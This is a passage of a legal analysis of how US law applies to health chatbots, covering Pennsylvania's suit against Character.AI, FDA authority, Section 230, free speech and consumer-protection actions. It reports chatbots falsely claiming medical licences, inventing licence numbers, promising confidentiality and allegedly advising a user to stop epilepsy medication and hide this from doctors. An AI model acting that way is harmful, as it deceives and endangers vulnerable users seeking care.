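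Becker's list of AI-specific laws, however, suggests that practice acts may not plainly cover chatbots. If they did, legislators would have had less reason to pass separate bans on AI systems using medical titles. The new laws do not prove that the practice acts fail, since legislators may have wanted only to remove doubt or add penalties, but they do suggest that many legislators were unwilling to rely on those acts. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont as of November 2026.

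Dechert is the most reserved of the firms. It discusses the lawsuit alongside the new legislation without predicting that either will prevail. Its note also shows how a new law could limit a disclaimer defense. Character Technologies argues, in Dechert's summary, that a user who has been told a conversation is fictional cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it. Under a bill that the New York Senate passed on 26 May, chatbot operators could not escape liability by telling users that they are talking to a machine, and could face penalties of up to $15,000 a day. In Pennsylvania, the court would have to decide how much legal weight the disclaimers carry. The reliance argument is probably weaker against the medical board than against an injured user, because the board need not prove harm.

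Brown's position has more difficulty settling who is responsible for a character that a user created, which Alston & Bird raises as an open question. Randi Seigel of the law firm Manatt calls the suit novel for this reason in *Health Chatbot Disputes Spark Questions Of Oversight*, an article for the legal news service Law360 (Payne, 2026). According to Seigel, the character presents itself as a health care provider but the underlying tool does not, so the court may have to decide how closely a developer must police its users. A technology-neutral statute may not specify how much policing is required.

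In August the scholars Roee Amir, Vardit Ravitsky and Glenn Cohen raised a more basic objection in the Petrie-Flom Center's *The Limits of Unauthorized-Practice in Regulating Mental Health AI*. They argue that Emilie may be an outlier because companies have strong incentives to stop their chatbots from claiming medical licences, especially now that a board has sued over it. Once companies do, regulators will be left with chatbots that provide something like care without claiming any credentials. The scholars think these cases may call for rules designed for conversational AI.

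White's experiment suggests that role-play and companion sites are not fixing the problem as quickly as this argument implies. The scholars' objection is stronger for general-purpose assistants, which usually identify themselves as AI and still answer medical questions. Existing law therefore looks adequate for false credentials, if courts hold companies responsible for what their chatbots say. The Pennsylvania suit provides almost no evidence that existing law is adequate for medical advice given without any claim to a licence.

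### Whether the FDA is holding back

Cooley is the most confident of the firms about the FDA's authority. It considers the existing framework "more than sufficient" to cover chatbots that diagnose or recommend treatment, and attributes the lack of enforcement to timing and limited resources. Brown does not discuss the FDA. The difference matters to hospitals and software companies because Cooley warns that a federal case could follow a state one.

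Christopher Robertson, a professor of law and public health at Boston University, is much more critical of the agency. He told Payne that the FDA is "giving companies carte blanche like the Wild Wild West" even though Congress has clearly given it authority to act. On this view, the agency has chosen not to treat chatbots as devices, which lets companies evade their responsibilities under federal law.

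Robertson also rejects as "fallacious" the idea that a product must fall under either device law or state rules on the practice of medicine, but not both. Robertson claims only that trying to practise medicine does not exempt a product from device law, which is easier to defend than Becker's suggestion that practising medicine may help to show that a chatbot is a device. The point matters because the FDA has reportedly declined to comment on Utah's prescribing programme, saying the programme falls outside its purview.

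Daniel Aaron, a law professor at the University of Utah, agrees with Robertson on the scope of the statute and told Payne that its exceptions do not cover autonomous AI. The two are not independent sources, however, because they had already written together about the FDA's role in Utah, in *The First AI Drug Prescriber* (Aaron and Robertson, 2026).

Critics of the FDA agree that it could do more but give different reasons for its inaction. Cooley points to a lack of resources, Robertson to the agency's own choice, and Jordan Cohen to a "hands-off, AI maximalist approach" across the federal government. In May there was little evidence to decide between these explanations, partly because the FDA declined to tell Payne whether doctor chatbots fall under federal regulation at all. A short-staffed agency might still act after a well-publicised death, but one that has decided to leave chatbots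 alone probably would not until its policy changed.

Before the lawsuit, the magazine Reason (2025) defended the FDA's restraint, arguing that applying device rules to wellness chatbots would be a mistake. Device manufacturers have to pay an annual registration fee of $11,423, prepare evidence before selling a product, and report on its performance afterwards. Reason considers these requirements unjustified because the chatbots are not intended to treat a specific disease and so are not devices. The fee would be trivial for a company like OpenAI, but preparing the evidence would not. The argument is reasonable for a chatbot that suggests breathing exercises, but much less so for one that offers to assess a user's depression.

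Even the narrower claim that the FDA was doing nothing needs some qualification. Its advisory committee on digital health met in autumn 2025 to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI. The agency had also already cleared UpDoc's insulin app, although the company did not announce this until 25 June 2026, about five weeks after Becker's article. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* describes the clearance as evidence of a viable route to market for software that lets patients talk to a language model. Becker was still right that the FDA had issued no specific guidance and had taken no enforcement action against the many companies that had not applied for permission.

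Steptoe notes that another federal agency, the Federal Trade Commission, had issued compulsory orders to seven companies whose chatbots act as companions. The same newsletter mentions about a dozen private lawsuits over ChatGPT's role in suicides and other mental health harms, now combined in a San Francisco court. These lawsuits could change products more than any state's licensing case because the families can seek damages.

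### Whether the rules form a patchwork

Becker describes a "rapidly changing patchwork of new and existing state regimes" that creates uncertainty for developers, health care providers and users. *Governing AI for Mental Health*, a paper that argues for a federal framework, contrasts the new laws in Illinois, which regulates how clinicians use AI, and Utah, which regulates mental health chatbots directly and does not ban them. Authorities within a state can also disagree. Jordan Cohen told TechTarget that medical boards are "their own kingdom" and could take a different position from an attorney general or a health department. Utah's licensing board was already at odds with the state's AI office by then.

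The older laws are much more alike than the AI-specific ones. McDermott notes that virtually every state has a prohibition similar to Pennsylvania's, which is why it sees the suit as a possible model. Many enforcers could act against a chatbot company under these laws, but they would all apply the same basic rule that it must not claim a medical licence it does not have. The patchwork comes largely from the AI-specific laws, which by Brown's account are not needed to fill a gap. To that extent, the claim that existing laws are enough is in tension with the claim that companies face a patchwork.

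Congress could reduce the variation or add to it. Alston & Bird describes the CHATBOT Act, a bill introduced in March 2026 that would prohibit companies from implying that a chatbot holds a professional licence. The Federal Trade Commission and affected individuals could enforce it. Unless the bill displaced state law, companies would have to comply with one more set of rules. Cooley discusses President Trump's executive order of December 2025, which directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws and asks for a proposal to pre-empt them. The order does not itself pre-empt any state law, and it concerns AI laws, so a general licensing statute is a less obvious target.

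### What would confirm or weaken each claim

A defeat for Pennsylvania would weaken some of the four claims more than others. It would be strong evidence against relying on old licensing laws, but attorneys general could keep suing under consumer-protection law, so states might still lead enforcement.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| States are leading enforcement | Further suits or settlements, especially from medical boards and against companies other than Character.AI | No second case from a medical board, or private lawsuits and federal agencies forcing most of the changes |
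| Existing laws are enough | A court applies a practice act to a chatbot, ideally one that claimed no licence | A court finds that a company is not responsible for its chatbot's words, or states win mainly under new AI laws |
| The FDA has authority and is not using it | The FDA accepts that consumer chatbots can be devices but continues to leave them alone | The FDA takes enforcement action, or a court rules that such chatbots are not devices |
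| The result is an uncertain patchwork | States impose conflicting duties, or authorities in the same state disagree about what is legal | Congress displaces state laws, or states adopt a common model |

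## Whether a court would find that a chatbot practised medicine

Licensing law can apply to a chatbot only if a court accepts several propositions, and Pennsylvania's case could fail on any of them. The court must find that the company is a "person" that can practise medicine, and that what Emilie wrote counts as practising medicine or offering to, even though no treatment followed. It must also find that the site's fiction labels do not negate Emilie's claim, and that the company is responsible for that claim even if a user created the character. Finally, it must find that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment protects the company.

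Character Technologies has said little about the case, but its public statements and its defence of an earlier lawsuit in Florida suggest what it would argue.

### Can a company practise medicine?

The board relies on two sections of the Medical Practice Act that apply to a "person", and a chatbot is not one. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal case in Florida about a teenager's suicide, Judge Anne Conway noted in passing that a chatbot is not a person and so has no constitutional rights. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman calls the remark a strawman because nobody had sued the chatbot or claimed rights for it. The Pennsylvania board has also sued the company rather than the chatbot.

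The company could make a weak argument that the statute applies only to human beings, because it tells the court to enjoin an offender until "he has been duly licensed" and a corporation can never be licensed. But Pennsylvania's general rules for interpreting statutes define "person" to include a corporation unless the context clearly indicates otherwise. Many states also ban corporations from practising medicine, which would be pointless if corporations were incapable of it. And the company's reading would let any business do with software what it could not lawfully do with an unlicensed employee.

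Attributing the chatbot's words to the company is harder. An employer is responsible for its employees under settled rules about agents, but courts developed those rules for people, and probably nobody at Character Technologies chose Emilie's words or knew about them. Brown's view that practice acts can cover software does not address this difficulty.

The state's best answer is probably that it wants an injunction, not a punishment. The provisions the Pennsylvania Department of State quotes in its petition mention neither knowledge nor intent, and an injunction concerns future conduct. Even if the company did not know in April what its characters were claiming, it has known since May.

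### A false claim without treatment

The company could argue that merely claiming to hold a licence falls outside the act's section on injunctions, which does not mention holding out. Even if a court agreed, the board can point to Emilie's suggestion that it could assess the investigator itself, which looks like an offer to practise medicine if a psychiatric assessment counts as medicine.

The company could argue that Emilie's offer of an assessment was fictional, like the doctor, because the chatbot had no appointment diary and could not write a prescription. But the software can produce the questions and answers that make up much of a psychiatric assessment, and the statute's words "attempt to offer" set a low threshold. The investigator's use of a free account probably does not matter, because the provisions in the petition do not make payment part of the offence.

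A false claim is therefore probably enough in Pennsylvania. Against a chatbot that claims no licence, a state would have to show that advice alone is practice. Courts have often accepted this when the adviser was human. Hardiman (2026), in *MacDonald v. President of the New Jersey State Board of Medical Examiners*, an opinion for the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, gives several examples:

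- In 1907 a New York court upheld the conviction of a defendant who gave no drugs but claimed to diagnose a disease and prescribed a diet.
- In 1943 a New Jersey court held that the owner of a food store had practised medicine by diagnosing people's ailments and giving an opinion on their cause.
- In 1978 a Mississippi court reached the same conclusion about a chiropractor who told a patient that certain vitamins would cure a disease.

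The food-store case is close to what a general-purpose assistant does when someone describes a rash and asks what it is. A company would argue that the shopkeeper was advising particular people, to whom he could also sell food, while its assistant gives information to anyone who asks. That argument weakens as the assistant's answers become more specific to one person's symptoms, drugs and doses.

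### Fiction labels and disclaimers

Character.AI's disclaimers tell users that "everything a Character says should be treated as fiction", according to a company statement quoted in *Lehigh professor calls Pennsylvania’s Character.AI lawsuit a ‘practical’ first step* (Smith, 2026). The disclaimers support a serious legal argument. An actor who plays a doctor on television does not hold himself out as a doctor, because the audience knows he is acting. If holding out requires a claim that somebody could take seriously, a fiction label may mean that the chatbot made no such claim.

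Goldman makes a version of this argument about *Garcia*. The mother in that case also alleged deceptive business practices, citing characters labelled "Psychologist" and "Therapist" whose descriptions listed expertise in specific treatments. To Goldman, this "sounds more like gameplay than the marketing of licensed services". Judge Conway let the claim continue, but at that stage she had to assume the mother's allegations were true.

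Lawyers who doubt the defence focus on what the chatbot does during the conversation. Troutman expects regulators to look past boilerplate warnings to the user's actual experience, especially when the software claims to be licensed. National Law Review's *When an AI Chatbot Calls Itself a Doctor* (2026) similarly suggests that disclaimers may not be enough where bots can offer assessments or give fake licence numbers to people seeking help with their health. The comparison with television also fails here, because a television doctor does not ask about the viewer's own symptoms or assure a viewer in Harrisburg that he holds a Pennsylvania licence.

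The outcome depends largely on which test the court adopts. If it asks what a reasonable user would have understood, the company has a decent defence, since people mostly visit the site to role-play. If it asks only whether the words claimed authority to practise, the label hardly matters. The board does not have to prove an injury, which points towards the second test but does not settle the matter, because the court would still have to find that the chatbot's words amounted to a claim to be a doctor.

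A court applying a reasonable-user test would also have to decide which users to consider. Brian Davison, a computer scientist at Lehigh University, told Smith that what is obvious to one kind of person will not necessarily be obvious to another. Licensing laws exist largely to protect people who cannot judge a practitioner for themselves, so a court might well consider a user who is depressed, alone and inclined to believe the chatbot's reply.

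### User-written characters and Section 230

The company's other public defence is that users create the characters. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania does not dispute this. In its announcement of the suit, it says that the platform lets users create characters "that can present themselves as professionals", and it treats this as part of the problem. On the day of the announcement, a user-created character called "Medical professional" told Smith, an editor at the news site Lehigh Daily, that it was a "trained, licensed mental health professional".

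The creator's share of the responsibility depends on which words the creator supplied. The petition does not say whether, besides the public profile, Emilie's creator wrote longer instructions that other users could not see. The company's position would improve if those instructions included a licence number, since otherwise its own model generated the number.

The same division matters for Section 230. Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* (2026) sets out the usual test for immunity. The defendant must provide or use an interactive computer service, the claim must treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of the information, and someone else must have provided that information. If all three conditions are met, the immunity applies however the claim is labelled, so enforcing a licensing statute would not by itself allow Pennsylvania to overcome it.

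Character Technologies should easily meet the first condition for Section 230 immunity but have great difficulty meeting the third. On 10 April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts held that Section 230 does not protect a provider that creates the challenged content or contributes to it. That case was about Instagram's design and does not bind a court in Pennsylvania. Crowell & Moring also note that many courts read the immunity more generously. Even those courts, though, usually protect a company's decisions about how to display other people's material, whereas Character Technologies' own model composes the chatbot's text during a conversation.

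The company could argue that its model only elaborates on the profile and the question that users supply. This argument might work for a chatbot that repeated its profile word for word, but it is much less convincing for a licence number that neither the character's creator nor the investigator appears to have typed.

Section 230 might therefore narrow the case without ending it. The company could seek immunity for displaying the title of psychiatrist, which a user may have written into the profile, but this defence looks weak for the false licence number. A court that accepted this distinction could leave the profile in place and still order the company to stop its model from inventing credentials.

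### Is a chatbot's output speech?

The First Amendment limits how states can restrict speech, so the company must first show that a chatbot's output is speech. *Garcia*, an important early ruling, did not settle the question. In that case, a mother sued Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had allegedly fallen in love with a Character.AI version of a *Game of Thrones* character, died by suicide. In May 2025, Judge Conway refused to dismiss most of her claims.

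In a passage quoted by Legal Newsline, the judge said the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together" by a language model are speech. She was "not prepared" to hold that they are speech "at this stage", so the company could still argue the point more fully later. She also found that the company could invoke its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, according to the Free Speech Center.

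AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that the first part of the ruling was mistaken, and Goldman calls it "clearly, categorically, unambiguously wrong". Goldman accepts that a court could ask who the speaker is, but rejects the idea that a string of words might not be speech.

This criticism is persuasive, and Pennsylvania would find it especially hard to answer. The board's case depends on Emilie's words conveying to the reader that the chatbot held a medical licence, so the state cannot easily argue that those words are not speech.

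No appeals court reviewed the ruling. Smith reports that Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle several families' lawsuits, and *Garcia* ended in a settlement too.

*Garcia* also exposed a conflict between the company's defences. According to Goldman, the defendants emphasised users' right to receive the chatbot's words rather than their own right to publish them. Goldman suggests that this let them avoid saying who had written the words and keep the option of denying, in other cases, that they were publishers. If Character Technologies claims Emilie's replies as its own protected speech, it largely gives up the argument it needs for Section 230, that the words came from somebody else. Relying on users' right to receive the words avoids this conflict, but that right is harder to invoke on behalf of people the words may have misled.

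### Professional speech after *NIFLA* and *Chiles*

If a chatbot's output is speech, courts decide how strictly to examine the law that restricts it. Under strict scrutiny, a state must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive. Intermediate scrutiny requires an important interest and a law that does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Rational-basis review is the most lenient standard, and most laws pass it.

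In *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), usually called *NIFLA*, the Supreme Court rejected the view that what professionals say to their clients receives less protection than other speech. States had some support for that view before the ruling. California had required certain crisis pregnancy centres to post notices telling low-income patients that the state paid for qualifying abortions. The court found no persuasive reason to treat professional speech as a separate category.

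It did recognise two kinds of law that generally do not face strict scrutiny. One requires businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information. The other regulates conduct and affects speech only incidentally, such as a rule that surgeons must explain the risks of an operation before a patient consents.

The US Supreme Court's ruling in *Chiles v. Salazar* made it much harder for a state to bring chatbots under the second exception by describing medical advice as treatment, and therefore as conduct. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor who uses only talk therapy, challenged a Colorado law against conversion therapy for minors, meaning attempts to change a young person's sexual orientation or gender identity. Colorado argued that it was regulating a treatment. On 31 March 2026 the court ruled 8–1 against the state, holding that her words did not become conduct just because the state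 called them treatment. A chatbot also offers only words, so its maker can use the same argument.

The decision is narrower than that reasoning may suggest. Colorado allowed counsellors to support a young client's identity but not to help change it, so its law favoured one opinion over another. The majority considered that an especially serious violation and sent the case back for stricter review. Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act does not favour one side in any medical debate.

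Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote separately that a law restricting the subject of medical speech without favouring a viewpoint would raise "a different and more difficult question". The majority distinguished Colorado's ban from traditional licensing laws, which concern a practitioner's qualifications. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the lone dissenter, would have let states regulate treatment even when a professional delivers it entirely in words.

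Five months later, in *MacDonald*, the appeals court considered a question close to Kagan's. Two specialists licensed in other states wanted to advise patients in New Jersey by video without getting a licence there. In an opinion by Hardiman, the court agreed with the doctors that medical advice is speech and that New Jersey's law restricts it based on its content. It also rejected the state's argument that the law governs conduct rather than speech.

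The doctors still lost, because states have uniformly required medical licences for well over a century, including for practice that consists only of talking, and those laws do not favour any medical opinion. Hardiman adds that people without a licence can still take part in public debate about medicine, even if they cannot diagnose or advise individual patients. The ruling, from a federal appeals court, does not bind Pennsylvania's state courts on this question, but it is the most useful precedent the board has.

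The ruling upholding New Jersey's licensing law may help a state less against a chatbot than against a doctor. The law survived intermediate scrutiny because it imposed only a slight burden on the two specialists who challenged it. They said a licence would cost $550 and take about three months, or $700 and a matter of weeks by a faster route. A chatbot cannot obtain a medical licence, so the requirement completely bans its maker from offering individual medical advice through it. A state would answer that licensing exists to exclude anyone who has not proved their competence, and a chatbot has not done so.

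The two sides in *MacDonald* also agreed that the specialists' advice was medicine. The court therefore did not decide how much other speech the states have traditionally restricted, and the maker of a general-purpose assistant would dispute that point.

Other courts could still weaken the board's position. Elizabeth Brokamp, a therapist who wanted to see clients in other states by video, challenged licensing rules in New York and Washington, D.C. She lost in New York, where a federal appeals court held in 2023 that the rule depended on a conversation's therapeutic purpose, not its content. She won before a trial court in Washington, D.C., and an appeal is pending, according to Reason's *Does the First Amendment protect the right to practice therapy* (2026). Her lawyers, the Institute for Justice, argue that states cannot require a licence for any occupation that consists of speech. If appeals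 courts accept that argument, states will find it very hard to treat a chatbot's advice as unlicensed practice.

### Why a false licence is easier to restrict than advice

These cases are mostly about advice. They are less of a threat to the board's claim about Emilie's licence, because fraud is one of the few kinds of speech that states can restrict without satisfying strict scrutiny.

A false statement is not automatically fraud. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), where a man had lied about receiving the Medal of Honor, the Supreme Court refused to let the government punish false statements in general. It is therefore not enough for a state to show that Emilie's licence number was wrong.

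Pennsylvania can probably prohibit false claims to hold a medical licence. Patients use licences to decide whom to trust with their health, and a licence loses much of its value if anyone can claim one. The company would reply that fraud normally requires intent to deceive and a victim who relied on the false claim, and that the board has alleged neither. If a court agreed, the state would have to rely instead on the long history of medical licensing, as New Jersey did.

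A ban on false credentials would not suppress opinions about medicine. Under such an order, Emilie could still discuss depression and recommend a treatment that most psychiatrists reject. An order against unlicensed advice would end those conversations, including any that were accurate and useful. A judge could check a licence number against the board's register without any medical judgment, but might need a great deal of it to separate advice from information.

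The company's best free-speech argument is that an order could be too broad. The First Amendment protects fiction, and adults may want to read or write stories with doctors in them. This is a good argument against making the company delete every fictional physician, but a much weaker one against barring characters from claiming to users that they hold a real state's licence. The petition is worded generally enough for a court to choose the narrower order.

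### The private suits against OpenAI

Several people have sued OpenAI over health advice from ChatGPT, which does not normally claim to be a doctor. Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, died in February 2026, and her parents sued in a California state court on 27 October. They allege that ChatGPT effectively practised medicine without a licence when it designed a schedule for tapering her anti-seizure medication, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

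According to the complaint, she reduced her daily dose of the drug, lamotrigine, from 400 milligrams to zero. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports that her parents are bringing product-liability claims and have also sued OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died* reports that ChatGPT allegedly also advised her to hide the changes from her doctors.

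A Florida pastor has also sued OpenAI in a California state court. He alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous and inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed seeking care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in a lung artery. The summary in Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* does not mention unlicensed practice.

A third plaintiff does make that accusation. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT violated California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health problems.

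OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, and it would probably say the same of ordinary ChatGPT. No court appears to have ruled in any of the three suits on whether ChatGPT practised medicine.

Because licensing boards normally enforce practice acts, a private plaintiff typically uses a breach to support another claim, such as negligence. The mother in *Garcia* did this with a Florida law on simulated sex with minors online, and Judge Conway let the claim proceed. Alleging unlicensed practice may also persuade a court to compare ChatGPT's answer with what a competent doctor would have said, a more demanding standard than most products face.

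However, the accusation is hard to fit into product liability law. In *Garcia*, Conway treated Character.AI as a product only where the harm came from defects in the app, not from the ideas or expressions in it. A tapering schedule is part of what ChatGPT said, so if a California court made the same distinction, Wan's parents might do better to argue that OpenAI should have built in a safeguard against unsupervised dosing advice.

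The table compares the board's case with the epilepsy suit at each link of the chain.

| Link | Emilie | ChatGPT in the epilepsy suit |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for the words | A user created the character | Stronger for the plaintiffs, because OpenAI offers the assistant itself |
| Practice or holding out | False licence and an offer of an assessment | Weaker, because the advice itself has to count as practice |
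| Labels and disclaimers | A fiction label, contradicted by a specific claim | Stronger for the plaintiffs, because the assistant was not playing a fictional doctor and a warning does not stop advice from being practice |
| Section 230 | A user may have written the title, while the model probably wrote the licence number | Stronger for the plaintiffs, because the disputed advice came from OpenAI's model |
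| First Amendment | A false credential, which is close to fraud | Weaker, because medical advice is speech |

The epilepsy suit has better facts on the second link than the other two suits. A dosing schedule for one patient's prescription drug is about as close to treatment as written advice can be. If ChatGPT also told her to hide this from her doctors, OpenAI would struggle to argue that the chatbot was only supplementing their care. The pastor's case may be harder, since mistaken reassurance does not always amount to a diagnosis.

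*Chiles* gives the plaintiffs some help against a First Amendment defense. The Supreme Court contrasted Colorado's law with malpractice suits, in which a patient must prove that a breach of duty caused an injury, and observed that these requirements can leave enough room for protected speech. A lawsuit over a particular death should therefore raise fewer constitutional problems than a licensing board's attempt to ban all unlicensed advice from chatbots.

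Unlike the Pennsylvania board, private plaintiffs have to prove harm. Wan's parents must show that stopping lamotrigine contributed to her death, and probably that she would not have stopped it without ChatGPT. The pastor must show that he would otherwise have sought care sooner, and that earlier treatment would have prevented at least some of his injury.

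## Attorneys general who used consumer-protection law

An attorney general can act against a health AI company without asking a court to decide whether software can practise medicine. Under consumer-protection law, the issue is whether the company misled people or treated them unfairly. Texas took this approach with a hospital AI company in September 2024, more than a year and a half before Pennsylvania's medical board sued over Emilie.

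### Texas and a hospital AI's error rate

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells generative AI that summarises patients' conditions for hospital staff and drafts clinical notes. At least four major Texas hospitals were giving the company patient data in real time, according to the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement* (2024).

The dispute was over Pieces's advertising, which claimed a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. A hallucination is a false statement that an AI system presents as fact. The attorney general's office concluded that this and similar figures were probably inaccurate and may have deceived hospitals about the product's safety.

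A rate that low is very hard to prove. Even if reviewers found no severe errors, they would have to check about 300,000 outputs to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000. They would also have to agree on which errors were severe.

The two sides settled through an assurance of voluntary compliance, which in Texas needs a district court's approval, according to the statute reproduced in Public.Law's *Tex. Bus. & Com. Code Section 17.58*. Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but Pieces paid none, as the law-firm blog Privacy World (2024) notes. Instead, the company accepted several duties for five years:

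- It must not make misleading or unsubstantiated claims about its products' accuracy, reliability or efficacy.
- If it advertises performance figures, it must clearly disclose what supports them. An independent auditor's findings are one way to do this, but the assurance does not oblige Pieces to hire an auditor.
- It must tell customers about harmful uses it knows of or could reasonably discover, the type of data and models behind the product, and the risks to patients.
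- It must answer the attorney general's questions about its compliance within 30 days.

Pieces told The HIPAA Journal, a trade publication on health privacy, that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and had stated its hallucination rate accurately. It also accused the attorney general's office of misrepresenting the agreement in its press release. The release is worded more strongly than the assurance and is not entirely consistent. In one passage the office says it found "deceptive claims", but in another it says only "likely inaccurate". The parties settled, so no court decided who was right.

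Pieces did not offer a chatbot to patients, so its settlement is only an indirect guide to what a state could do about one. But it shows that consumer-protection law can reach products that licensing law probably can't. A medical board would have had few grounds to act, since the software assisted hospital staff and no one alleged that it had claimed a licence. A company that advertises a health chatbot as almost free of errors takes much the same risk as Pieces did, even if the chatbot never calls itself a doctor.

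### The complaint to regulators in every state

In June 2025 campaigners from 22 groups asked the Federal Trade Commission and state regulators to apply consumer-protection and licensing law to chatbots posing as therapists. Their complaint, Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025), concerns Character.AI and Meta AI Studio, a similar service that lets users create chatbots on Meta's platforms.

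The federation tested the most popular therapy character on each site. Meta's character gave licence details for Washington, D.C., New York and Maryland, then for 33 other jurisdictions. The link it offered for verifying them led to a page that did not exist. Character.AI's "Therapist", with more than 46 million interactions, claimed two professional credentials but declined to give a licence number, saying its code of ethics forbade it.

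Another test bears on who is responsible for a user-created character. The federation made its own "Trauma therapist" on Character.AI and stated in the description that the provider was unlicensed. The character still claimed a North Carolina licence and gave the number 5255, which the federation could not find in the state social work board's register. Because the creator's description contradicted this claim, it is hard to blame anything but the company's model. However, the tester led the chatbot by saying they were glad to see it was licensed. This makes the exchange poor evidence that such characters claim false credentials unprompted, though a real user could easily mistake the character for a licensed provider.

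Confidentiality may be the stronger basis for a deception claim. Both popular characters promised confidentiality, and Meta's also said the law protected the conversation. But both companies' privacy policies allowed them to use what people typed for purposes such as marketing and product development. An attorney general can prove that contradiction from the companies' own documents.

Character.AI warned users of its Therapist character that it was "not a real person or licensed professional", in small text that disappeared after the first few messages. That warning contradicts any claim that the character is licensed, but it gives users no reason to doubt a promise to keep their conversations secret. Meta warned users more generally that some AI messages might be inaccurate or inappropriate, in a notice that also scrolled out of view.

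The federation reports that ChatGPT did not claim a psychiatric licence or confidentiality when tested. It also says Character.AI already blocked some characters, including Superman, for intellectual property reasons. Both facts suggest the companies could have done more to prevent false claims of credentials, although one test of ChatGPT is weak evidence.

### Texas's investigation of therapy chatbots

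On 18 August 2025, about ten weeks after the complaint, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced an investigation into whether Meta AI Studio and Character.AI had misleadingly marketed themselves as mental health tools. The Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Investigates Meta and Character.AI for Misleading Children* (2025) lists concerns close to the federation's: chatbots that impersonate licensed professionals, invent qualifications and promise privacy while the companies log conversations and use them for advertising. The office does not mention the complaint in its announcement, so the similarity does not prove that the complaint led to the investigation.

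Paxton's office formally demanded information from the companies, which is a sign of suspicion but not a finding that either broke the law. Texas was already investigating Character.AI under a state law on children's online safety.

The marketing allegation looks harder to prove against Character.AI than the privacy allegation. The company promotes its site as entertainment, so Texas would probably have to treat the characters' names, descriptions and replies as the company's marketing. The privacy allegation depends more on the company's own terms of service.

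More than 15 months later, Texas does not appear to have sued Character.AI, though it has sued other technology companies. On 22 May 2026 it sued the messaging platform Discord, alleging that the company exposed children to predators and deceived users about safety. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes that suit as part of a "recent flurry" of cases before Paxton's runoff for a US Senate nomination. Most attorneys general are elected, and a run of lawsuits can reflect the political calendar as well as legal judgment.

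### The letter to 13 companies

The letter that attorneys general sent to AI companies on 9 December 2025 has 42 signatures, from 38 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Texas, California and Kansas did not sign. The Kansas attorney general sent his own letter threatening civil and criminal liability, according to his office's *Kobach Confronts Big Tech’s AI Companion Chatbots* (2025). A separate letter on child safety, sent the previous August, had 44 signatories, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of State Attorneys General Issues Letter to AI Industry Leaders* (2025).

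The December letter went to the largest AI developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, and to companion services such as Character.AI and Replika. Its statement that unlicensed mental health advice is illegal therefore covers general-purpose assistants too. But the statement is one sentence in a passage mostly about criminal law, and its footnote cites only a few licensing statutes as examples, including one from Arizona, whose attorney general did not sign the letter.

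The attorneys general then made 16 demands, none of which would specifically stop a chatbot from giving mental health advice or claiming a licence. Most concern "sycophantic" outputs, which flatter or agree with users to win their approval, and "delusional" ones, which the letter defines as false or likely to mislead. An invented licence number would fit the second definition. The attorneys general wanted companies to:

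- test models for such outputs before release, and recall products if they cannot prevent dangerous ones;
- keep a clear warning permanently on the screen where users type;
- submit their models to independent audits that regulators can review;
- log incidents publicly and tell users who were exposed to harmful outputs;
- prevent chatbots from encouraging self-harm, drug use or secrecy from parents in conversations with children.

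The permanent warnings demanded would address the disappearing notices that the federation had found. They might also help the companies, because a warning that stays on the screen makes it harder to argue that a reasonable user was deceived.

Elsewhere in the letter, the attorneys general cite a report that a chatbot told a user of a child's account to stop taking prescribed mental health medication and explained how to hide this from their parents. That resembles the later allegation about ChatGPT and Bowen Wan's epilepsy drug. The attorneys general demanded better safeguards but did not accuse any particular company of unlicensed practice.

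They asked the companies to commit to the changes by 16 January 2026 and to reply by email to staff in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, so the public would not necessarily see the replies. The letter could not compel the companies to agree. Its main legal value may be as evidence of notice, because a company that received it would find it difficult to claim later that it did not know about these risks.

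### Kentucky's suit against Character.AI

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, signed the December letter. On 8 January 2026, eight days before the letter's deadline, he sued one of its recipients in Franklin Circuit Court (*Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies*). Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes the suit as the first chatbot harm case brought by a state.

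Coleman accuses the company of unfair and deceptive practices under the Kentucky Consumer Protection Act, and of unfairly collecting and exploiting children's data. The second accusation relies partly on a data privacy law that took effect about a week before the suit was filed, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Kentucky AG Files Lawsuit Against AI Chatbot*. The state also alleges violations of constitutional privacy rights and unjust enrichment, a claim that it would be unfair to let the company keep what it gained. The suit therefore uses both older and newer law, although none of these laws seems to have been written specifically for AI.

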